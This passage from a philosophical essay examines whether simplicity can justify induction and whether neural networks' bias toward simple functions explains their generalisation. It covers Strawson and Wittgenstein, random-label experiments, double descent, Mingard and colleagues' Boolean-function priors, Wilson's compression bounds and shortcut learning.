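Each of these replies tries to supply something that Hume found missing, but the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that nothing is missing. When we ask whether someone's belief about unobserved cases is justified, we want to know whether she has seen enough instances in enough different circumstances. Strawson thought that calling such observations "good evidence" is part of what the term means, and that being reasonable means proportioning one's beliefs to such evidence. He concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether induction in general is reasonable. In the comparison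 Henderson reports, we can consult the law of the land to find out whether a particular act is legal, but there is no further law by which the whole legal system could be legal or illegal.

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein had said that there are no grounds for believing that the simplest course of events will happen. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined someone who says that information about the past could not convince him about the future, and asked, "If these are not grounds, then what are grounds?" He no longer assumed that every ground has to be a logical one. He also came to think that some principles, like the hinges of a door, must stay fixed for inquiry to proceed, and that they need no argument of their own. Crispin Wright has developed this into the view that people are entitled to rely on the uniformity of nature without evidence for it. Wesley Salmon objected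 that accepting principles nobody can justify makes scientific method a matter of faith.

BonJour objects to Strawson that people want more from a justification than conformity to their usual standards. They want a reason to think that the conclusion is likely to be true. Strawson agreed that whether induction will continue to succeed is a question of fact, which the meaning of "reasonable" can't settle. But a sailor is asking that question when she wonders whether to trust the almanac. If Strawson is right, it is reasonable for her to trust it, but we still have no reason to think that she will arrive safely.

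His argument is also weaker for simplicity than for induction in general. The standards he mentions are the number and variety of instances, and these can't favor the line y = x over its cubic rival, because both have the same three instances. He would have to add that preferring the line is part of what "reasonable" means. That is plausible when we have only three points and no other information, since someone who predicted 10 without being able to give a reason would seem not to understand what evidence is. It is much less plausible in science. Crick thought the razor dangerous in biology, and Dubova and colleagues suggest that researchers who know little about a subject may do well to start with a complex model and simplify it later. They aren't misusing the word "reasonable", even if they are mistaken.

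### The assumption each defence still needs

| Defence | What it has to assume | What follows if we grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity as a basic principle (Swinburne, Chen) | Simpler laws are more probable before any evidence | The simplest law that fits deserves more belief than its rivals |
| Weighting programs by their length (Solomonoff) | A computable process produces the data, and one computer is a suitable choice | Predictions become accurate eventually |
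| Facts about the subject (Sober, Norton) | The facts hold for unobserved cases too | Some particular inductions are good |
| Past success (Black, van Cleve) | The rule used to extend the record is reliable | People can be justified in believing that it is reliable |
| Guarantees relative to a class (Sterkenburg and Grünwald) | New cases come from the same distribution, and the class contains a good hypothesis | The method will probably predict well |
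| Efficient inquiry (Kelly) | Scientists should limit how often they change their minds in the worst case | Scientists should try simple laws first |
| The meaning of "reasonable" (Strawson) | Our standards of evidence include simplicity | Preferring simple laws is reasonable, whether or not they predict well |

Kelly and Strawson avoid Hume's circle because neither concludes that the next prediction is likely to be correct. The other defences support predictions, at least in the long run, but each relies on a claim about the world or about prior probabilities that someone could deny without contradiction, as Chen acknowledges. Nobody has yet shown from logic and the observed cases alone that we should trust the simplest law's next prediction. Wittgenstein's critics would do better to argue about which further assumption is the most reasonable.

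## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

Every method of prediction has an inductive bias. In most of the methods discussed so far, a person sets it in advance by ranking curves or choosing a hypothesis class. Nobody sets the bias of a neural network this directly, but researchers can measure it and sometimes change it.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels and the last gives a score for each possible label.

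Training usually starts from random weights. A program compares the network's output with the correct answers, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes wx, and w is 0.5 when the program reaches a training case with input 2 and correct output 2. The network outputs 1, so the squared error is 1. Raising w to 0.7 changes the output to 1.4 and cuts the squared error to 0.36. The program repeats such steps many times, usually with a small random batch of cases for each step, in a procedure called stochastic gradient descent.

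A network's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can compute with any setting of its weights. The capacity of this class is usually too great for the classical bounds to be useful. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with so many parameters don't overfit.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They used the true labels first, then trained the same networks on labels picked at random. Guessing gives the right label for 10% of new images.

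| Network | Number of weights | Accuracy on new images after training on true labels | Accuracy on the training images with random labels | Accuracy on new images after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

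The networks took only slightly longer to fit random labels than true ones. They could even fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any set of labels for n cases, each described by d numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many.

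Each network had the same capacity and training procedure in both conditions, yet it predicted well in one and no better than chance in the other, so capacity alone can't explain the good predictions. Penalties for complexity can't fully explain them either, because the researchers had turned these off for the results in the table. Turning on two standard aids to generalisation raised Inception's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of the total.

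When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them but still learned whatever real pattern remained. Their errors on new images rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. Even training on entirely random labels can affect later learning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks this way before training them on new images with true labels. The first stage sometimes helped, but under certain conditions it did harm because the later layers had become too specialised.

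### Test error that falls twice

According to the classical account of overfitting, errors on new cases first fall and then rise as a hypothesis class grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that errors can fall again as the class grows further, a pattern they called double descent. They measured the size of a class by its number of parameters.

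Their clearest example was a simplified network with fixed random weights in its first layer, so training set only the coefficients that combine the units' outputs. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. As they added units, the test error fell and then rose to a peak at 10,000 units, where the network first had enough units to fit every training image. At that point it was useless for classifying new digits. With still more units, the error fell again and ended up lower than that of the best of the smaller networks.

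Beyond the peak, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Adding units gave them more sets to choose from, so they could find one with a smaller norm. In an example with ten data points, a perfect fit using 40 units had a norm of about 695 (after an adjustment for the number of units), while one using 4,000 units had a norm of about 159 and was visibly smoother. They call choosing the smoothest function that fits the data a form of Occam's razor. On their account, the larger class of functions gives better predictions because it contains a simpler function that fits.

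This kind of simplicity is not the same as a short description. Consider again the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and all the cubics y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ that pass through them. For the line y = x, the squares of the four coefficients add up to 1. For the cubic with the smallest norm, they add up to only about 0.38, because it spreads its coefficients more evenly:

y ≈ 0.340 + 0.376x + 0.340x² − 0.057x³

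This curve gives about 3.66 at x = 4, so someone who minimises the norm would reject both the line's prediction of 4 and the other cubic's 10.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary networks with one hidden layer, where training sets all the weights. With 4,000 digit images and ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. They warned that when the data set is large, only very large networks reach the second fall in error. A network might need a billion weights to reach the peak on ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes. Many networks at the time had fewer.

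They also reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and each possible end point is called a leaf. The researchers first added leaves to each tree until the trees fitted the data, and then added more trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that these are two different ways to enlarge a model, and that putting them on one axis creates the second fall in error. More leaves make a tree more flexible, while averaging more trees makes the predictions smoother. Curth and colleagues objected similarly to the result for the simplified network, where extra units no longer add flexibility in the same way once the fit is perfect. When they counted the parameters that effectively shape predictions on new cases, the U-shaped curve returned.

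Their objection covers trees, related methods and linear regression, but not deep networks trained by gradient descent. It is convincing for the methods it covers, and it largely agrees with Belkin and colleagues' own explanation. Both groups conclude that the raw number of parameters is a poor measure of the fitted function's complexity.

### Measuring the probability of each function

If networks favour simple functions, this should be visible before they are trained. Chris Mingard and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025. They studied Boolean functions, which take a row of 0s and 1s and give a single 0 or 1. With two input digits, the possible rows are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 can be written as its outputs for those rows in order, 0110. With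 seven input digits there are 128 rows, so each function can be written as a string of 128 digits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

The researchers took a network with ten layers of 40 units, which is large enough to compute any of these functions. They picked its weights at random from a bell curve and recorded which function the untrained network computed. They did this 100 million times. The proportion of samples in which a function appears estimates its prior probability. Solomonoff's theory similarly bases the probability of an output on random programs.

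The researchers measured a function's complexity with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv devised in 1976 and that is related to file compression. It reads the function's string of outputs and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it, so regular strings get low scores. The researchers averaged the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplied the average by seven. They gave a string of all 0s or all 1s a score of 7, and the highest score they observed was 179. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general.

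A few functions came up again and again in 100 million samples, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared twice if every function were equally probable. With ordinary starting weights, the probability of a function was close to 1/(89r), where r is its rank by frequency. This gives about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.011% for the hundredth. The common functions were simple, and a function's probability roughly halved with each extra unit of complexity.

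### Weakening the bias

Earlier researchers had also found this bias, but they couldn't change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why the networks predicted well. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If the starting weights are large, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, giving unrelated outputs for similar inputs. In the limit of infinitely many layers, infinitely wide layers and infinitely large weights, every function is equally probable. The researchers could weaken the bias by raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8, without changing the number of units or layers. The same change made hardly any difference to a ReLU network.

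They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until neither made any errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and one picked at random gets half the test cases wrong on average.

| Function to learn | Network with the strong bias | Network with the weakened bias | Random choice among functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
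| Simple | Makes the fewest errors | Makes significantly more errors | Wrong half the time |
| More complex | Still ahead, by less | Closer to the other network | Wrong half the time |
| Very complex | Performs poorly | Performs poorly | Wrong half the time |

The researchers trained each version from 1,000 different starting points for each target. The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the other typically learned one more complex. In a further experiment with 100 training cases, they looked at 10,000 samples from each version. The strongly biased network's solutions all had a complexity of about 70 or less, and the other network's all had a complexity of about 70 or more.

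The second network still had a considerable bias, giving the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability by the researchers' estimate. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity, so a bias has to be very strong to make up for this. If each function's probability also halves with each unit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another. If the probability falls only by a factor of 2⁰·⁸ per unit, each complex function is still less probable than each simple one, but the network is about a million times as likely to compute some function with a complexity of 130 as one with a complexity of 30.

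Mingard and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to predict which functions the trained networks would compute. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random training cases, while one that is wrong on 1% has about a 53% chance. The researchers grouped functions by complexity and multiplied these probabilities by the priors from their random samples. The predictions closely matched the complexities of the functions that training produced, although the calculation used no information about training.

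They then trained networks on 1,000 digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers again led to more errors on new images. The difference between the strongly and weakly biased networks shrank when they randomised 25% or 50% of the digit labels, which makes the target function more complex. These networks are too large for the Bayesian calculation, so this evidence is less direct.

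### What comes from the network and what comes from training

A bias that appears in untrained networks can't come from training. It doesn't come entirely from the architecture either, because Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by changing only the size of the starting weights. How much that size matters depends on the activation function.

In 2024 Damien Teney and colleagues examined several kinds of untrained networks and similarly concluded that a bias towards simplicity comes from particular components and is not a property of all neural networks. ReLU networks favoured simple functions over a wide range of depths and weight sizes, but networks with some other activation functions computed more complex functions as their weights grew.

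The activation function also affects predictions far from the data. The graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, so beyond some point it is a straight line. A tanh network's graph eventually levels off if its last layer only adds up the outputs of the units. A ReLU network and a tanh network could therefore both fit the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) perfectly and still give very different predictions at x = 1,000.

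Training may add its own bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models gradient descent finds a perfect fit with a small norm, even when the training objective doesn't reward a small norm. The family of cubics is such a model. Even in this simple case, the result depends on the starting point. If a program starts with all four coefficients at zero and repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the squared error on the three points, it ends at the curve that predicts 3.66. If it starts with the coefficients of the cubic that predicts 10, the error is already zero, so the coefficients never change.

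For deep networks the contribution of training is less clear. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) review evidence on both sides in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier and longer version of their paper. In one comparison, using images and film reviews, training produced a given function with about the same probability as picking weights at random until the network fitted the data. But networks trained on small batches can be up to 5% more accurate than the same networks trained on large ones, and several studies found that training picks up simple patterns before complex ones. They think training accounts for some of the differences between good networks, but that the main bias is present before training. That is plausible for the small networks they tested, though they accept that training probably contributes much more in large language models.

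### Larger networks

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so researchers can see directly which sequences it favours. In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences of numbers from formulas and measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. They found that GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to less complex sequences. They also found a preference for low complexity in untrained language models, whose weights were random.

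The result for random weights shows that training data can't be the only source of the preference. GPT-3's preference is harder to interpret, because people write 2, 4, 6, 8 far more often than four unrelated numbers, and a model trained on their writing would learn this. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these experiments are only weak evidence about current language models.

More recent evidence comes from large networks that forecast quantities over time, such as traffic or electricity use. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) compared two of these networks, Chronos and Chronos-Bolt. The two have similar sizes and training data, but Chronos reads one value at a time, while Chronos-Bolt usually reads patches of 16. The researchers measured complexity by frequency, so a slow wave counts as simple and a fast one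 as complex. They then gave two versions of Chronos-Bolt the sum of a slow wave and a fast one. The version that read patches of 16 largely missed the fast wave, and the version that read single values did much better.

Yu and colleagues suggest that part of this bias comes from the training data, because slow changes dominate in many real series and fast ones often look like noise. In these models, then, the preference for simple patterns depends both on a design choice and on which patterns happened to be common in the real-world data.

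### Tasks that call for a different bias

Engineers designed Chronos-Bolt to improve on Chronos, and tested their changes on standard datasets. But other researchers found in 2025 that the original Chronos gives better forecasts for chaotic systems, in which fast changes carry essential information. Whether a bias towards slow waves improves forecasts therefore depends on the kind of series.

Teney and colleagues looked for such cases systematically in 2025. Instead of using ReLU for every task, they had a program search for the activation function that worked best on each one. For image classification, it found functions nearly identical to the standard ones. For some other tasks, including predictions from tables of data and certain arithmetic problems, it found functions that favour more complex outputs and predict better. Neural networks had often done badly on these kinds of task.

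A simple function can also fit the data for the wrong reason. Suppose all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A network can label every photograph correctly from the colour of the ground, but it will then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts Occam's razor as sensible in general, but recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have defeated engineers for decades, because they are likely to be shortcuts. For hard problems, it suggests first training a small, low-capacity network. If that network succeeds, the data probably contain a shortcut, and its results can help decide which training cases to weight more heavily when training a larger network.

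### Whether the result depends on the measure of complexity

These researchers all write about simplicity, but they measure different things.

| Researchers | What makes a function or sequence complex |
|---|---|
| Belkin and colleagues | It has large coefficients |
| Mingard and colleagues, Boolean functions | Its list of outputs contains many distinct patterns |
| Mingard and colleagues, images | Small changes to an image often change its label |
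| Goldblum and colleagues | Only a large formula produces it |
| Teney and colleagues, untrained networks | It contains fast waves or high powers of the input, or its outputs are hard to compress |
| Yu and colleagues | It rises and falls quickly |

For Boolean functions, Mingard and colleagues checked whether their result depended on measuring complexity by counting patterns. They also measured it by how evenly the outputs divide into 0s and 1s, and by the length of a logical formula, much like Feldman's measure for human categories. The details changed, but on all three measures the network with ordinary starting weights was much more likely to compute simple functions than a random choice would be, and the chaotic network was closer to a random choice.

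They had also proved an exact result about the first of these measures for a perceptron, a network with only one layer. If its weights are random and it has no added constant, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally probable. Laplace made the same assumption about the number of favourable cases in a population. Here too, this equal probability makes each function with nearly all its outputs the same far more probable than each function with an even mixture.

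Although the measures agree on average, networks don't favour every simple function. A function of five binary digits has 32 outputs, one for each input. If the outputs are 0011 repeated eight times, the function copies the fourth digit. If they are 1001 repeated eight times, it checks whether the last two digits are the same. Both strings are very regular, and both functions take only a few words to describe. Yet the second function never appeared in 100 million random samples, and a network trained on half the inputs did not learn it well. The same network did worse than guessing on the parity function, which checks whether the number of 1s is even. A short program can compute parity, but changing any single digit changes its output. With seven digits and 100 of the 128 cases used for training, networks learned both kinds of function well, so the bias against them can be overcome.

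In general, the networks rarely compute complex functions, but they may also rarely compute some simple ones. The functions they favour seem to be distinguished more by insensitivity to small changes in the input than by short descriptions, although the two usually go together. The result of counting patterns also depends on the order in which one lists the inputs. Mingard and colleagues used the natural order of binary numbers, and they acknowledge that a much more complicated order would change the scores. They reply that describing such an order would take extra digits, but this assumes a language in which the usual order is the simple one.

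The norm of a set of coefficients depends on the language in the same way. Suppose we measure x from 2 instead of from 0, and write the cubics through the three points in powers of (x − 2). The class contains exactly the same curves as before, but the one with the smallest norm is now

y = 2 + ½(x − 2) + ½(x − 2)³,

and it predicts 7 at x = 4 instead of 3.66. A program that starts with all its coefficients at zero and follows gradient descent will reach one prediction or the other depending on where the programmer put the zero of the scale.

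## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

Many researchers use this bias to explain why neural networks generalise, that is, predict correctly on cases outside the training data. They reason that an enormous number of functions fit the training data perfectly, that training finds a simple one, and that simple functions predict new cases well. Experiments support the first two claims, at least for small networks and some measures of simplicity, but Wittgenstein thought nobody had grounds to believe the third.

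Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that real networks fit random labels almost perfectly, which they could not do if training could reach only a few of the functions a network can compute. This counts against one way of avoiding the third claim, which is to suppose that training is restricted in this way, so that the effective hypothesis class has a low capacity and the classical guarantees apply.

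Noisy data cause a further problem for the classical guarantees. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, so that even the best possible function mislabels 10% of new cases. A network that interpolates fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so its training error is zero, but its true error is at least 10%. This gap stays at 10 percentage points or more however much data we collect, so no valid bound on it can be smaller.

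### Wilson's case that existing theory is enough

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson agrees that capacity doesn't explain these results, but argues that other theories have been able to explain them for decades. The classical advice was to restrict the hypothesis class. Wilson instead recommends a "soft" inductive bias, which allows every function but prefers some to others.

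He illustrates this with polynomials of high degree. A program chooses the coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on to minimise

misfit to the data + w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

where γ is greater than 1, so higher powers of x cost more. The program can use a high power if the data demand it, but otherwise it keeps to low ones. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 15 fitted in this way with an unpenalised one of the same degree and with a quadratic. On three problems of varying complexity, and with every amount of data he tried, the penalised polynomial predicted at least as well as the other two.

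This penalty also improves on the plain norm in the three-point case. Among the cubics that pass through (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the one with the lowest penalty gives these values at x = 4:

| γ | Penalty on powers of x | Penalty on powers of (x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain norm) | 3.66 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 3.89 | 4.06 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With a steep penalty, the choice of zero on the scale hardly matters, and both versions come close to the straight line. The choice of variable still matters, because someone who applies the same penalty to z, the quantity that turns the cubic rival into a straight line, will predict that y is about 10.

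Wilson's main theoretical argument uses compression. He begins with the weighted version of the "Occam's Razor" theorem from statistical learning theory, which gives each function h a weight P(h) in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training cases. Wilson makes the weight depend on how far someone can compress the function. If it fits in a file of C bits, using a code chosen in advance, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. To apply the formula, an engineer trains a network by any method, counts its training errors, compresses it and measures the file.

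The small Inception network trained on 50,000 photographs has about 1.6 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up more than 50 million bits, so the formula gives a useless limit, far above 1. If someone compressed the trained network to 5,000 bits without adding errors, its true error would be at most 0.19 above its training error, with δ = 0.05.

Now suppose the same network has learned random labels. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 50,000 photographs one of ten labels, and files of under 166,000 bits can represent only a tiny fraction of them. A network that reproduces typical random labels therefore needs a file at least that large, and the formula gives a limit above 1. This means the formula can guarantee good predictions after training on true labels but not after training on random ones, a distinction that could not be drawn from capacity. According to Wilson, researchers have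 obtained informative limits of this kind for networks with millions and billions of weights.

### The step that remains unproved

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that accounts like this are incomplete. The classical theorems connect the simplicity of a hypothesis class to good predictions, but the newer accounts rely on a preference for single functions with a low norm or a short description, and no known theorem shows that such functions generally predict better. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

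Compression bounds apply to the particular function that training has found, so they seem to provide the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are informative only if the functions that fit the data have short files in the chosen code, and the theorem does not imply that they do. Here Lotfi and colleagues, who developed some of the bounds, appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, which is an assumption about the data.

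The bounds are still useful despite this reply. An engineer who has compressed her network to 5,000 bits doesn't have to assume that it can be compressed that far, and she has good reason to trust it on new cases from the same source. But Herrmann's objection to the original theorem applies here too. A code that gave short files to bizarre functions would have provided the same assurance if one of those functions had fitted the data. The formula doesn't explain why the functions that fit photographs are short in ordinary codes.

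The formula also gives a poor account of networks that fit noise and still predict well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin found in 2021 that, in certain simplified models, the fitted function is the sum of a smooth part and a "spiky" part. The spikes fit the noisy training labels but are so narrow that they rarely affect new cases. Such a function can predict well, but it does not have a short description. If 10% of the 50,000 labels are wrong at random, the description has to record which ones are wrong and their incorrect values, which takes about 39,000 bits. The formula's upper limit on the true error is then at least 0.52, even if the spikes do no harm and the true error is close to 0.10. A researcher who attributes the network's success to simplicity therefore has to mean that one part of the function is smooth, and ignore the length of the whole function's description.

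### Why simple functions might suit the data

The explanation also needs a reason to expect the functions that networks favour to match the data. A bold answer is that the world itself is simple. We could adopt this as a basic principle, as Chen does for the laws of physics, or infer it from the success of neural networks. Mingard and colleagues lean towards inferring it. They suggest that networks succeed on so many scientific problems because their inductive biases reflect something deep about the structure of nature, and that we could learn about nature by studying them.

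Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt such a general assumption. They also object to treating the success of networks as evidence that the world is simple, because the world's simplicity was supposed to explain that success. This objection is hasty, since scientists often accept a hypothesis because it would explain something they have observed. A more serious problem is that "the world is simple" explains very little without a measure of simplicity. Low norm, few distinct patterns and slow waves are different properties, and for some tasks Teney and colleagues got better predictions from networks that favour more complex functions.

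A more modest answer is that people make datasets simple when they collect them, by deciding what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to include. An image classifier receives only the colour values of the pixels, so people don't insert the patterns by hand, but their choices may still leave patterns that a program can find by trying many functions and favouring simple ones. This is plausible for curated images but much less plausible for text from the internet, which people wrote for their own purposes and which researchers mostly collect as they find it.

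In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward accept that networks tend to learn functions with a low norm, but object that this alone doesn't explain why such functions predict well. Their explanation, for images, is that most of an image is smooth. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, with abrupt changes where one object ends and another begins. Functions that vary little within a region and sharply at its edges suit such data.

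Batterman and Woodward draw on measurements that Ruderman and Bialek made in the 1990s from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Ruderman and Bialek calculated how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, which is high for fine detail and low for broad areas of light and shade. They found that

S(k) = A / k^(2 − η)

where S(k) is the strength of the variation, A depends on the overall contrast, and η is a constant. If η were zero, doubling the frequency would divide the strength by four, whether we started from coarse patterns or fine ones. The statistics therefore look the same at different magnifications, and coarse patterns dominate. In an image of pure noise, with every pixel independent of the rest, all frequencies would be equally strong.

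These relations between pairs of pixels help separate objects from their backgrounds. Batterman and Woodward argue that a network also has to use relations among three or more pixels to tell cats from dogs. It helps that few photographs show anything halfway between a cat and a dog. They conclude that current networks may fail to learn from data without such structure, and report that this happens.

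A referee objected that one can always redescribe a helpful fact about the data as a restriction on the functions a network will choose. That is true, but the restriction leads to good predictions only if the data suit it, so explaining generalisation still requires facts about the data.

Sterkenburg and colleagues call such explanations a retreat, because researchers who adopt them give up a general principle and study one domain at a time. They also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would use the word "simplicity" for the structure they identify. But this is a retreat only for people who expected a general principle. Sober and Norton would have predicted it, because they hold that simplicity stands in for facts about the subject. Of the three answers, this one also best explains why the same bias helps with photographs but hurts with some tables of data.

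### Whether networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor

There might still be a general explanation if neural networks approximated Solomonoff's predictor, whose total error is finite whenever a computable process generates the data. Mingard and colleagues point out that their networks, like Solomonoff's predictor, give some prior probability to a very wide range of hypotheses, and much more to the simple ones. They leave open whether this connection is superficial or profound.

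In his review of Solomonoff's theory, Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison is meaningful. Any method that assigns probabilities corresponds to a code, in which a sequence with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Every predictor, even one that expects all patterns to break tomorrow, therefore favours sequences that are short in some code. Mingard and colleagues found that their networks' bias matches a code related to file compression, but this doesn't connect the networks to a uniquely correct measure of simplicity.

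Even a close resemblance wouldn't give networks the guarantee, because by Putnam's argument no computable approximation can have it. The networks' difficulty with parity, which a short program can compute, also counts against a close resemblance. Sterkenburg recommends asking which data a network's bias suits and which it doesn't, as one would for any other method.

### New cases under changed conditions

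Most of these experiments and guarantees concern new cases from the same source as the training data. Researchers typically train a network on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. A network that relies on a shortcut can do very well on such a test and still fail when conditions change.

Suppose we want a network to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. In all 10,000 training photographs, the water birds are in front of water and the land birds are in front of land. A rule that classifies each bird by the background fits every training photograph, and so does a rule that classifies it by its bill and feet. If the background rule compresses to 200 bits and the anatomical rule to 2,000, Wilson's formula with δ = 0.05 limits the true error to 8.7% for the background rule and 26.5% for the anatomical rule.

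Now someone takes photographs at a zoo, where half the birds of each kind stand in front of the other kind's usual background. The background rule gets half of them wrong, while the anatomical rule gets them all right. The simpler background rule had the better guarantee but made worse predictions. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to photographs from the original source.

More photographs from that source would not have helped, because the two rules would have given the same answers for those as well. The problem has the same form as Goodman's riddle, except that the rules start to differ when the place changes rather than after a certain date. We can tell which rule to trust because we know what makes a bird a water bird, and we didn't learn that from the photographs or from the length of the rules.

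### How the amount of data changes what a network learns

In practice a few of the training photographs would probably show a duck on grass. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how such exceptions can lead a network to give up a simple rule once it has enough data. They treat learning as an attempt to record the training labels in as few bits as possible. For N training cases,

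total cost = bits needed to state the rule + N × average bits per label

The average bits per label measure what the rule leaves uncertain. A perfect rule leaves nothing, while a rule that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits. With little data, the cost of stating the rule matters most, so a simple rule wins. As N grows, a more accurate rule eventually repays its extra length. If we keep the invented lengths of 200 and 2,000 bits for the two bird rules, the anatomical rule becomes cheaper at these points:

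| Birds in front of the other background | Bits per label under the background rule | Photographs needed before the anatomical rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | It never is |
| 5% | 0.29 | About 6,300 |
| 10% | 0.47 | About 3,800 |
| 25% | 0.81 | About 2,200 |

Marty and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits, which small networks had to classify as less than five or not. In one experiment the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so in 75% of the images. The theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when they have little data and on shape when they have more. To see which feature a network was using, the researchers shuffled the colours or the shapes among the test images and measured how far its accuracy fell. The networks switched from colour to shape at about the predicted amount of data, though gradually.

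In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable under changed conditions. The researchers reversed 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also used two colour schemes equally often, with opposite meanings, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image showed which scheme applied, using one of 50 patterns for each scheme. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the reversed ones. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied mostly on shape. With a large amount, they switched to the patterns, which would not help with images that had unfamiliar patterns. In this experiment, the preference for simplicity kept the networks from relying on an unreliable rule, but only while data were limited.

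Marty and colleagues varied how accurate the features were and how many patterns a network had to memorise. Across these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a straight line. The network switched to shape earlier when colour was less accurate, and switched away from shape later when there were more patterns to memorise.

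The theory fits these results very well, but the test is less independent than it appears from the figure. To measure how complex a feature is, the researchers trained networks on images in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra bits the networks needed before they had learned it. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that we can predict how networks choose between two features from how quickly they learn each one separately, but not that they prefer features that are simple by some standard unrelated to networks. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the theory doesn't yet cover features that overlap or that each predict part of the label.

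### What this success shows about Hume's question

The success of neural networks at classifying photographs shows that photographs contain patterns that the functions favoured by networks can capture. If the labels were unrelated to the contents of the photographs, no inductive bias would have helped the networks generalise, just as none helped the networks that learned random labels. These patterns would exist even if people had no taste for simplicity.

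However, engineers did choose the networks, by trying many designs and keeping those that predicted well on standard datasets. This is why the surviving designs suit data of that kind. Quine explained our innate standards of similarity in much the same way, and his explanation has the same limit. Past tests give engineers no reason to choose between two designs whose predictions will first differ tomorrow.

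Participants in the debate about generalisation also take for granted much of what Hume questioned. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that none of them disputes that training cases and new cases come from one unchanging distribution. The debate is about why networks predict well if that assumption holds. A test on 10,000 photographs shows how many of them a network labelled correctly. An engineer who expects the network to do equally well on next year's photographs is making an induction from the test, and the bird example shows how such an induction can fail.

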